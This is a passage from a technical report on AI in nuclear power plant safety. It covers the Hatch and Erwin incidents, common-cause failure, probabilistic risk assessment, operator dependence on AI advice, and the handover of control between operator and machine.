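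An AI system could cause similar trouble even if all its outputs were correct, because tools that combine readings from many parts of a plant need connections to those parts and add traffic to the network. The trouble would probably also be harder to investigate. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect the causes of AI failures to be difficult to determine, because nobody can yet trace clearly how such a system's output follows from its inputs.

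### Hatch: an office computer and a real loss of water

On 7 March 2008, an engineer updated the software on a computer on the Hatch nuclear plant's business network in Georgia. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reported that the computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and that the update synchronised data between the two. When the office computer restarted, it reset the data in the control system. Unit 2 tripped automatically and stayed shut down for 48 hours.

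Accounts of what happened next differ. Krebs wrote that the safety systems mistook missing data for a drop in cooling water, which would make the trip a false alarm. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records a real loss of feedwater, the water that replaces what the reactor boils away. The water level fell to the trip point and continued down to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark, which was still about 90 inches (2.3 metres) above the top of the fuel. The accounts would be compatible if the reset data made the control system cut off the feedwater, although neither describes that step. The plant's notification is the better evidence for the water level because it was filed within hours, but that was before the cause was known.

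Two back-up cooling systems started automatically and restored the level. The flow from one of them oscillated until the operators switched it to manual control. NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) records that water left in that system's oil had corroded its turbine controls and led to unplanned repairs. Inspectors did not link the corrosion to the oscillation. Even so, a back-up system can already have a latent failure when a software error triggers it.

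Software started this event, but the same unit had a similar one in 1988, when an air bubble in its water system stopped the feedwater pumps. One of the two back-up pumps started but did not reach full output because a switch had failed. NRC estimated the chance of core damage in an event like that at 2 in 100,000.

The plant's technicians knew about the two-way connection between the business and control networks before the 2008 update but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that it would synchronise data in both directions. This accident is probably the closest precedent for today's AI tools, many of which run on office systems and draw on plant data. It should be less likely now because the NRC has since required every plant to have an approved cybersecurity plan. A link that physically carries data in only one direction would prevent it, but a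 tool that needs to write results back into plant systems would reopen the path from the business network to the control network.

### A fuel plant restarted before a test

Facilities that make or recycle nuclear fuel handle uranium in chemical processes that can overheat or accidentally start a chain reaction, even though they have no reactor. WISE Uranium Project, an information service on the uranium industry, reports that on 8 January 2026, work on heaters in a recovery process at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, made it necessary to test a temperature switch. The switch turns off the heaters before the process gets hot enough for a "red oil" accident, in which a mixture of solvent and nitric acid can decompose violently.

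Staff restarted the process the next day without doing the test. About two hours later they noticed the omission and shut the process down safely. When they tested the switch, it failed in the unsafe direction. They replaced it, and the new one passed its test on 14 January.

In this case the fault passed from maintenance into operation because of missing paperwork, and people stopped it by checking the records. Plants already use AI for such paperwork. A good tool could have blocked the restart until someone entered a test result, but a bad one could have summarised the job as finished because similar jobs usually end with a successful test.

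Maintenance and configuration errors at fuel facilities have a long history. NRC (1991) warned licensees that modifications and maintenance could disable the alarms that detect accidental chain reactions, and advised testing the alarms afterward. A misconfigured data module caused a false signal in the monitoring of such an alarm, according to NRC's *Information Notices* for 2011.

### Less maintenance, more reactor trips

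The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) devised a hypothetical case in which a safety problem starts with an AI system that has no direct safety role. The system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends doing some maintenance tasks less often. The plant follows the advice, and the turbine starts to trip without good reason. Each turbine trip leads to a reactor trip, so the protection system has to act more often. The regulators consider this unacceptable in itself, because a plant should not put unnecessary demands on its protection system.

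The expected number of failed reactor trips per year is the number of times per year the plant needs a trip, multiplied by the chance that the protection system fails when called on. If the plant needs trips twice as often, the expected number of failed trips doubles, even though the protection system is as reliable as before.

An AI could reasonably advise a plant to replace a part less often. If the plant replaces the part every five years and it never fails, the plant's records contain no data on how it performs in year eight. A model trained on those records may rate the part as very reliable and the replacements as unnecessary. Any resulting failures would appear only years later, and by then the plant might have applied the same advice to many other parts. Engineers could reduce this danger by first extending the interval for a few parts and inspecting those closely.

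Parts of this kind are also used in both ordinary and safety equipment. In November 2008, a power supply in a condensate valve's controller caused Hatch's other reactor, unit 1, to trip. The NRC reported that the plant replaced this power supply, the one in unit 2's feedwater level controller, and those of timer cards for unit 2's emergency diesel generators. If an AI recommended longer intervals for all power supplies, it could make trips more frequent and the emergency generators less reliable.

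Labeling a process "low risk" can hide a problem. Harrison and Smith, in *Perceived Low Risk Processes Can Be Important*, describe a fuel plant where an annual inspection in 2016 found large amounts of uranium in a ventilation scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust air. The amount may have exceeded the limit set to prevent an accidental chain reaction. A program that ranks inspections by their past findings might well have recommended inspecting such a scrubber less often.

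Digital faults already cause some reactor trips. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched 1,580 reports that US plants filed with the NRC from 2016 to 2023. They found 43 events involving digital control equipment, 20 of them related to software. These faults caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6% of the total. Turbine and feedwater controls were among the systems most often involved. Faults in ordinary digital equipment therefore do reach the protection system, causing two or three trips a year across the US fleet, though none of these figures measures AI.

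### Why several copies can fail together

Protection systems use several channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, so that one broken part cannot prevent a trip. Suppose either of two channels can trip the reactor, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a software error or a wrong calibration. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. With p as the chance that one channel fails and n as the number of channels, the chance that all fail is roughly

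P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For two channels, the probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million. The pair is therefore about 50 times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent, and adding more channels barely helps.

| Channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
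|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 5.1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 5.0 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 5.0 in 100,000 |

Many real protection systems trip only when at least two of four channels agree. This changes the contribution from independent failures, but shared failures remain the main concern.

With the same numbers and one demand a year, the two-channel system would fail to trip the reactor about once in 20,000 years. If poor maintenance advice doubled the demands, it would fail once in 10,000 years. If the plant also applied the advice to the protection channels and each became twice as likely to fail, the two effects would multiply, and the system would fail roughly once in 5,000 years. A calculation that treated the effects as unrelated would miss that both came from the same advice. A failed automatic trip would not necessarily cause an accident, since operators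 can trip the reactor by hand and other systems can respond.

Copies of an AI model could have a beta factor far above 5%. If two channels run the same fixed model on the same readings, they give the same answer, so every model error affects both. With a beta factor of 100%, the pair fails as often as a single channel. Separate sensors help a little, because noise makes the inputs differ slightly, but both copies would still lack training on the same situations.

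CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that a common-cause failure can also affect several sites if they use the same AI system. If an owner of 20 reactors installed a faulty update at all of them on the same day, it might lose power from many of them at once, before any plant could warn the others. A shared model also has an advantage, because engineers who find an error at one site can correct it at every site. Installing updates at one plant first would keep that advantage and reduce the risk.

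It is unclear what value of β to use even for conventional digital equipment. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier review in which Brookhaven National Laboratory found 18 potential or confirmed common-cause events among 97 digital events between 2005 and 2015. That 19% share is not a β value, because the reports cover only events serious enough to file and some of the 18 were only potential cases. In a second, broader database, the cause was unknown for 61% of the software-related events and 89% of the hardware-related ones. The full study, NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, proposes adding digital failures to the agency's reliability databases. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

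### Separation, diversity and the NRC's 2023 policy

Engineers use two main methods to prevent common-cause failures. One is separation, both between the channels of a protection system and between the protection and control systems. Each channel has its own room, cables and power supply, and any data link out of the protection system is one-way. Browns Ferry and Hatch both added separation after their incidents, Browns Ferry by installing firewalls and Hatch by disconnecting servers.

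Separation doesn't help when two isolated channels contain the same mistake. The other method, diversity, addresses this by using different kinds of equipment, such as analogue back-ups, or measuring different quantities, such as pressure and neutron flux. Different software is a weaker form of diversity than it may seem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, because some cases were difficult for everyone. Two AI models from different suppliers could share errors for the same reason, or because they were trained on the same simulator or plant records.

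The strongest arrangement is therefore the parallel conventional system that Bye described, as long as it doesn't share the AI's data or sensors. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest pairing AI with the simplest technology that can keep the AI's unknown failures from doing harm. Output limits on a single controller are one example, but an independent protection system also covers failures in the limits. Independent equipment can still fail to protect the plant. At Three Mile Island it worked until the operators turned it down, and a skipped test like the one in Erwin can disable an independent switch.

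The NRC's 1993 policy on common-cause failure in digital systems required applicants to assume that a software error could disable every channel of a digital protection system, and to show that the plant could still cope. Usually this meant adding a back-up of a different kind. In May 2023 the commissioners widened the policy to allow risk-informed arguments, based on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. If the risk is low enough, applicants can justify other measures, and can even leave out an automatic back-up of a different kind. The control room still needs independent displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions, unless the applicant shows that another approach is equally safe.

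The commissioners wrote this policy for digital systems in general. Its new flexibility seems hard to use for AI, because a risk-informed argument needs an estimate of how often the system fails. Without a credible estimate, a supplier who wants AI in a protection system would have to assume that the AI fails and rely on a conventional back-up.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow opened *Normal Accidents* (1984) with Three Mile Island and argued that some technologies will always produce accidents like it. He attributed these accidents to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see directly. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to improvise. Where both properties are present, small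 failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody understands in time. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

On this view, adding safety devices can make matters worse, because every device adds connections and can produce misleading signals. Organisation can't solve the problem either, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't fully provide both. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

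A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They also studied Diablo Canyon, the nuclear plant where Atomic Canyon later installed its first AI tool. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, rewarded people for reporting their own errors, and had several people watch the same operation. Their way of making decisions also answered Perrow's point about control. People followed the hierarchy in routine work, but in a crisis whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank.

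Neither theory is easy to test. An accident seems to confirm Perrow's theory, but a long period without one does not refute it, because the theory allows accidents to be rare. The Berkeley group studied organisations while things were going well, which can't show that no disaster was coming. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found enough near-accidents to favour Perrow. Leveson and colleagues later criticised both sides. They argued that air traffic control is a poor example of a tightly coupled system, because it is safe partly as a result of keeping aircraft far apart.

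The nuclear incidents only partly support Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection of water. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning. At Hatch, staff had found the dangerous connection before it caused a shutdown. Better learning from known problems could have prevented both the Three Mile Island accident and the Hatch shutdown, as the Berkeley group would expect. Browns Ferry fits Perrow's account better, because devices with no obvious relation failed together through a shared network. Perrow would also have approved of the remedy there, which was to disconnect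 them.

AI adds connections between systems, including some through shared training data that wiring diagrams don't show, and it can act faster than people can follow. It could also help an organisation learn. A search tool that finds events by meaning might have led someone at Three Mile Island to the Davis-Besse report. But the human checks that the Berkeley group observed worked because people reached their judgements separately. If an operator and an engineer both ask the same model about a strange reading, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one opinion. A plant could keep the second check by requiring one of them to work from the instruments alone.

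## How analysts estimate the chance of a serious accident

A second check adds little if it tends to fail whenever the first one does. Nuclear analysts quantify this problem with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates what can go wrong in a plant, how likely it is and what would follow. Analysts can use it to show how an AI error would combine with other failures, but they need a failure rate for the AI, and nobody yet has a tested way to estimate one.

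### Event trees and fault trees

The NRC published the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the study showed that engineers could break a catastrophe down into smaller events, give each one a probability and combine the probabilities. Analysts still use the study's two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees.

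An event tree starts with a disturbance and branches forward in time according to whether each safety function works or fails. A fault tree traces one failed function back to its possible causes. Analysts add the probabilities of these causes if any one of them is enough to produce the failure, and multiply them if several independent causes must occur together.

Suppose the pumps feeding a plant's steam generators stop once in ten years, and two emergency pumps can take over. Each emergency pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and both need the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000. The fault tree gives the chance of having no emergency water as 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.0011. If operators also fail to find another source of water one time in ten, the event tree gives 0.1 × 0.0011 × 0.1, or about one accident in 90,000 years. About nine-tenths of that risk comes from the shared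 power supply. These figures are invented, but in real plants, too, most of the risk often comes from failures of shared equipment.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes three levels of nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Level 1 estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged, level 2 the chance that the containment fails and releases radioactive material, and level 3 the harm to people and the environment off site. The inputs come from operating records, component tests and expert judgement. For level 1, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. Regulators also require an analysis without probabilities, in which the plant has to withstand a fixed set of accidents under pessimistic assumptions.

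The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, a review panel appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. But the study had rated small leaks and operator errors as more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that most worried regulators at the time, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident involved a small leak that operators misread. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method the study used, has been more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for predicting how often accidents will happen.

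### How analysts estimate operators' errors

Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to make errors. Type A errors are made before a disturbance, such as leaving a valve closed after maintenance. Type B errors start a disturbance, and type C errors are made in responding to it. Bye reports that analysts are debating whether type A errors will come to dominate. If engineers use AI to design plants and some of its assumptions are false, operators may have to deal with hidden faults that nobody expected.

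The best-known method for estimating human error is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. Analysts split a job into tasks, give each task an error probability and combine the results. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, starts from one error in 100 diagnoses and one in 1,000 actions. Analysts then adjust these figures for conditions such as stress, training and the time available.

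Multiplying such figures as if errors were independent would make accidents look far too unlikely. A crew that misjudges a leak will probably base its next decision on the same misjudgement. THERP therefore raises the chance of a second error once the first has happened. In the table, P is the chance of the second error by itself.

| Dependence on the first error | Chance of the second error | If P is 1% |
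|---|---|---|
| None | P | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine all five rows into one formula:

chance of the second error = d + (1 − d)P

Here d is the degree of dependence, which can be 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. In a share d of cases the second error follows automatically from the first, and in the rest it occurs at its usual rate, P. The beta factor for common-cause failures works in much the same way. When dependence is high (d = 50%), better training hardly changes the result. Cutting P from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of the second error only from 50.5% to 50.05%.

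Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for their values of d and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park estimated d from the errors of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Their values for eight pairs of tasks ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" level.

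These estimates are very uncertain because each depends on only one or two students who failed both tasks. One of the 100% values comes from a single student out of 16. The estimates are also biased upwards because all eight pairs are ones where at least one student failed both tasks. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator, and they call their analysis preliminary.

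The NRC's newer guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, relies less on fixed levels of dependence. Analysts first decide whether two errors are independent or completely dependent. For pairs in between, they can make a quick, rough estimate or work out how the first error changes the conditions for the second.

### A wrong AI diagnosis in the event tree

Suppose an AI adviser gives a wrong diagnosis in one disturbance out of 100, an operator who judges independently misses one in 100 of these errors, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 times. These figures are illustrative. If the three failures are independent, the chance of all three in one disturbance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million.

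If the operator depends heavily on the AI, the chance of missing the error rises from 1% to 50.5%, and the result rises to about 5 in 10 million, fifty times as high. Swain and Guttmann wrote their formulas for successive human tasks, so using them for an AI followed by a human is an analogy. It seems reasonable, because an operator who has accepted a wrong diagnosis is in much the same position as one who has made it. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend that analysts usually build the link directly into the risk model when a digital fault affects operators' actions.

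A more accurate AI could increase the risk. If the AI errs only once in 1,000 times but operators move from independent checking to high dependence, the risk is 5 in 100 million, five times the original figure. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that experts check less when they use highly accurate systems and become less likely to notice an error.

The calculation still leaves out the effect that an operator's beliefs can have on the protection system, as they did at Three Mile Island. If operators who accept a wrong diagnosis disable the protection system in one case out of 100, its failure rate in those cases rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The chance that everything fails then rises to about 5 in 100,000, another hundredfold increase. With ten disturbances a year, that would be one failure in about 2,000 years, although other layers of defence might still prevent core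 damage.

### Why the AI's failure rate is hard to find

The AI's error rate in this example is assumed, and there is no accepted method for measuring it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC gave several reasons in 2024. More complex systems have many more internal states, which makes them harder to test adequately. Test results can also quickly go out of date if the system keeps learning. Because an AI may fail in unexpected ways, analysts may not know which branches to draw. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly says that classical PRA assumes people can specify most failures in advance.

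Event trees also fit some AI errors poorly because each branch has only two outcomes, working or failing, while the bias in an estimate may grow a little with each pass around the control loop. Earlier NRC research, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that analysts may need dynamic methods, which track the plant's state over time, when the timing and order of digital faults affect an accident.

Liu and colleagues concluded that American records do not yet support routine estimates of reliability even for conventional digital equipment. The records list failures but do not consistently show how many devices were in use, for how many hours, or how often they had to operate. Analysts need those totals to calculate a failure rate.

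If a system passes n random tests without a failure, analysts can be 95% confident that its overall failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 successful tests, and one in a million takes about 3 million. A fast simulator could run that many, but the formula holds only if the tests include each situation as often as it will arise at the plant. Even then, an AI that always fails in a condition that arises once in 100,000 demands would have about a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 tests.

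### Proposals for measuring AI reliability

One method, called LADDR, gives a machine-learning model's prediction a lower reliability score the further the plant's current state is from the training data. Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023) developed it in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* and tried it on a neural network that predicted safety-related quantities while a reactor was losing coolant flow.

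Shorthill, Chen and colleagues addressed this problem in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2024), an Idaho National Laboratory report from the same month as the regulators' paper. Their case study was a machine-learning model that estimated the temperature at the centre of the fuel in EBR-II, a former experimental reactor in Idaho, during a loss of coolant flow. They included a temperature sensor whose readings drifted. They warn that their analyses demonstrate methods and do not fully represent any real control system.

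A low score could be a useful signal to switch to a conventional controller. To get the failure probability that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs, engineers would first have to establish how often predictions with a given score are correct. A model can also fail on inputs close to its training data, as Framatome's copied controllers did when they broke a safety limit under familiar patterns of demand.

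The Idaho framework also contains BAHAMAS, a method for estimating software reliability that borrows from human reliability analysis. Analysts estimate how likely developers are to make mistakes at each stage of their work and how likely reviews are to catch them. The method suits software that people write line by line. Many of a learned model's errors come from its data and training, and the method could miss these.

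Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes testing a fixed neural network separately in different bands of its input. Analysts would summarise the results for each band as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure rate is and fits easily into a PRA. If they start by treating all rates as equally plausible, the mean of the distribution after f failures in n tests is (f + 1)/(n + 2). With no failures in 10,000 tests, that is about one in 10,000.

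Valiaveedu offers a blank table for such results, with three example bands, and reports no tests. In practice, the combinations of bands would multiply quickly. Ten inputs with three bands each make 59,049 combinations, and testing each one 10,000 times would take about 590 million runs. For a system that keeps learning, Valiaveedu wants engineers to map how its behaviour changes with each update.

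*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a broader framework called PRA for AI. Assessors identify hazards, trace how features of an AI system could lead to harm in society, place each risk in a band such as "high" or "low", and record their assumptions. This could help a company compare different uses of AI, but these bands are too coarse for a plant's fault tree, where the difference between one failure in 1,000 and one in 10,000 can decide whether a design is acceptable.

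### Making the safety case without the missing number

Bye argues that the industry does not need new principles for AI, because the safety requirements stay the same whatever the technology, the three questions of PRA still apply, and the safety claim can rest on a conventional system running in parallel. In the worked example, an analyst could avoid having to estimate the AI's reliability by assuming that it is always wrong and always misleads the operator. With only the protection system left, the chance of failure is one in 10,000 per disturbance. If that is too high, adding an independent conventional back-up that fails one time in 100 would reduce it to one in a million.

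This is the most practical answer available, but it works only if the AI doesn't weaken the conventional systems or make the plant need them more often. The hundredfold increase in the example occurred because an operator could disable the protection. The method also gives the AI no credit for preventing accidents, so it can't show whether a plant is better off with the AI.

Bye also thinks that most modern methods of human reliability analysis will still work, since they start from the operator's role rather than the technology. Bye says only "Maybe not" when asked whether AI creates failure modes that other automation does not. SPAR-H gives some support to this view. Its multiplier for a missing or misleading display is 50, which raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1% to 50%. This is almost the same as THERP's figure for high dependence. Analysts can therefore fit misleading AI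 advice into existing methods. It is unknown whether 50 is the right multiplier for a language model that also gives fluent reasons for its wrong advice.

### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding dangerous behaviour without assigning probabilities. It is based on the observation that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because a person or automated system gives a command that is wrong for the situation.

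Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. For each command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then work out what could cause each unsafe command. The table applies the four ways to a hypothetical AI that advises operators on emergency cooling.

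| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The AI doesn't recommend more water as the core begins to dry out |
| Given when it is dangerous | The AI recommends less water during a leak |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI recommends closing a leaking valve only after the fuel has overheated |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The AI recommends ending the injection before the core is cool |

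In the second row, the AI might treat a high water level in the pressuriser as proof that the core is full, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Engineers could then require the AI to confirm from temperature and pressure that the water is not boiling before it recommends injecting less water. They can set this requirement before the AI exists and without knowing its error rate.

STPA doesn't estimate how often an unsafe command will occur, so analysts can't use it to show that a plant meets a numerical target or to decide which of 200 dangerous commands to deal with first. It also depends on an accurate diagram. At Hatch, an analyst who didn't know that an office computer could write data to the control system would have left that connection out of the diagram.

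The Idaho framework combines the two approaches by adding the unsafe commands identified through STPA to fault trees. Analysts then again need failure rates they don't have, though they at least know which failures they need rates for. Shorthill and colleagues also used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to help apply STPA, first to a car's automatic emergency brake and then to one channel of a Korean reactor's protection system. This could save time, but people would still need to search separately for unusual hazards the model missed.

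### What event reports reveal about digital control rooms

Studies of conventional digital control rooms give some idea of how screens contribute to errors. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 events reported by Chinese plants between 2021 and 2025. Forty-six involved a faulty procedure or a departure from one, and 22 involved a problem with labels, layout or displays. In 19 events, the display problem caused or worsened the procedural one. In one of these, an operator thought the symbol "O" on a valve display meant closed when it meant open.

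The study's abstract overstates its results. It gives the share of events with interface problems as 42.6%, but that figure covers only the less serious class of events, and the share for all 59 is 37%. The abstract also states that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a procedural deviation. That is true only of the odds, the ratio of events with a deviation to events without one. Deviations occurred in 86% of events with interface problems and 73% of the others, so the likelihood was less than a fifth higher. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

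The team also trained a machine-learning model to identify the procedural events. It was right 68% of the time, whereas labeling every event procedural would have been right 78% of the time. In a separate experiment, six graduate students made 22 errors in 518 checks of plant readings, and six of those errors came from confusing similar names or codes. The researchers had deliberately included similar names and codes, so the experiment shows that these can mislead people but doesn't measure how often this happens in a plant.

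Event reports leave out the many times when operators did the same task correctly. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that could help fill this gap by recording each operator's clicks and cursor movements in a simulator, then identifying steps where people often make errors or take unusually long. A similar system could record each piece of AI advice, whether it was right and whether the operator followed it. With enough recorded cases of wrong advice, analysts could estimate the degree of dependence directly instead of taking it from THERP.

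### Is an operator with AI better than an operator alone?

An AI adviser can be imperfect and still make a plant safer, because operators also make mistakes. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, cite estimates that human failure causes 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. Such figures make a weak case for replacing people, because they leave out the accidents that people prevented. What matters is how often an operator with AI makes a wrong decision, compared with the same operator without it:

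chance of a wrong decision with AI = q × m + (1 − q) × c

Here q is the chance that the AI is wrong, m the chance that the operator then follows it, and c the chance that the operator errs even though the AI is right. With the earlier figures of q = 1% and m = 50.5%, the operator follows wrong advice in about 0.5% of cases. If an operator working alone errs in 1% of cases, the AI lowers the total error rate only if correct advice cuts that rate by more than half. If c falls to 0.1%, the total is about 0.6%, a reduction of about 40%.

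If an AI is right 94% of the time, the figure Bye mentions, its wrong advice alone would cause errors in 3% of cases. The operator would do better without it, even if its correct advice prevented every other mistake. The 94% is also an average, and an AI is likely to be least accurate in unusual disturbances, where operators have little experience and most need help.

An AI that checks a decision after the operator has made it avoids some of this trouble. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Detection and Mitigation of Human Factor Errors* (Sethu, Kotla and colleagues, 2023) reviews eight kinds of AI system that could reduce human error in nuclear plants, including systems that detect faulty sensors, monitor operators or validate their actions. If operators make errors 1% of the time and a validation system catches nine errors out of ten, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.1%. Even if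 operators become careless and err twice as often, that rate is still only 0.2%.

False alarms limit that benefit. Suppose the system also flags 5% of correct actions. In 1,000 actions with ten errors, it would give nine useful warnings and about 50 false ones, and operators might soon start ignoring them all.

Reviews of these tools are generally favourable. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, by researchers at the University of Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory, covers several safety-critical industries and concludes that AI can be useful against human error. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues find that combining AI with models of human thinking markedly improves predictions of error, but they call for better data and rigorous validation. Preventing errors is also harder than predicting them more accurately, because the warning has to reach the operator in time and the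 operator has to believe it.

A direct test would give crews the same simulated disturbances with and without AI, and some of the AI's advice would be wrong. Researchers would need about 8,000 diagnoses in each group to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.6%. They would need far fewer if they chose difficult disturbances in which operators often make mistakes, which are also the cases where the result matters most.

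## What goes wrong when control passes between machine and operator

An AI adviser leaves the operator in control, but once a machine runs part of the plant, the operator becomes its back-up and has to take over when it fails or reaches its limits. Takeovers therefore tend to happen when the plant is already in an unusual state, and the operator may have spent the previous hours mostly watching.

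### Five steps and the time they take

A handover from machine to operator has five steps. First, the operator or the machine notices that one is needed. The machine then requests it, or the operator announces it. The operator works out what state the plant is in, takes control, and confirms that everyone agrees who has it.

Working out the plant's state will often be the slowest part of taking over. According to *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on air traffic management, the person taking over has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it, which may take longer than doing the job without automation. For example, if an automatic controller has been opening a valve further to make up for a leak, the operator finds a normal water level and a valve open unusually wide. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional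 circuits and readily see when one malfunctions, which they could not do with a neural network.

Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 5 to announce the takeover, 60 to understand the plant's state, 5 to switch to manual and 5 to confirm the switch, for a total of 85 seconds. Meanwhile, power is rising towards a trip limit 10 percentage points above its starting value. The time left before the trip when the alarm sounds is the remaining margin divided by the rate of rise.

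| Rise per second | Rise before the alarm | Time left | Enough for an 85-second takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2 points | 16 seconds | No |
| 0.05 points | 2 points | 160 seconds | Yes |
| 0.05 points | 8 points | 40 seconds | No |

These figures are invented, but they show why a slow fault does not guarantee enough time. In the last row, power rises as slowly as in the second, but the alarm comes too late to leave enough margin. Crews also vary in how quickly they understand the plant. If one in ten needs 150 seconds, its takeover lasts 175 seconds and fails even in the second row, although the average takeover across all crews lasts only 94 seconds.

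Designers in several countries already follow a rule that safety systems must cope with the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action. Operators can do well when they have roughly that much time. At Forsmark 1 in Sweden in July 2006, an electrical fault disabled many control room displays and kept two of the four emergency generators from supplying power automatically. The other two kept the reactor safe, and after about 22 minutes the operators restored the missing power by hand.

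### Unsafe ways to pass control

Mascherona and colleagues argue that high automation is acceptable only if control can pass between human and machine, in either direction, at acceptable risk. They used STPA, the method for finding unsafe commands, to examine two of their five levels of automation: shared control, and machine control under human supervision. They published part of a longer list of unsafe actions, and the table lists the published ones by the stage at which each occurs.

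| Stage | Unsafe action by the operator | Unsafe action by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | Doesn't watch for warning signs, or keeps watching after they have appeared | Misses or misreads its own faults, or checks for the wrong signs |
| Requesting the change | Asks for control too late, or at a moment when only the machine can control the process safely | Asks for help too late or not at all |
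| Taking control | Ignores the machine's request, takes over without understanding the plant's state, or doesn't finish | Fails to take over from an operator who has stopped responding, or does so too late |
| Handing control to the machine | Does so despite signs of a fault, or fails to do so when only the machine can cope | |

An operator can therefore err by taking control too late or too early. Training crews to take over faster would reduce late takeovers, but it could lead more operators to take control before they know what the plant is doing.

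The causes on the machine's side include false or missing sensor signals, loss of power, radiation damage, wrong software requirements, gaps in the training data, and noise that the software treats as a real signal. Operators may trust the automation too much or too little, lack training or experience, or lose concentration. The display can also present the warning signs badly.

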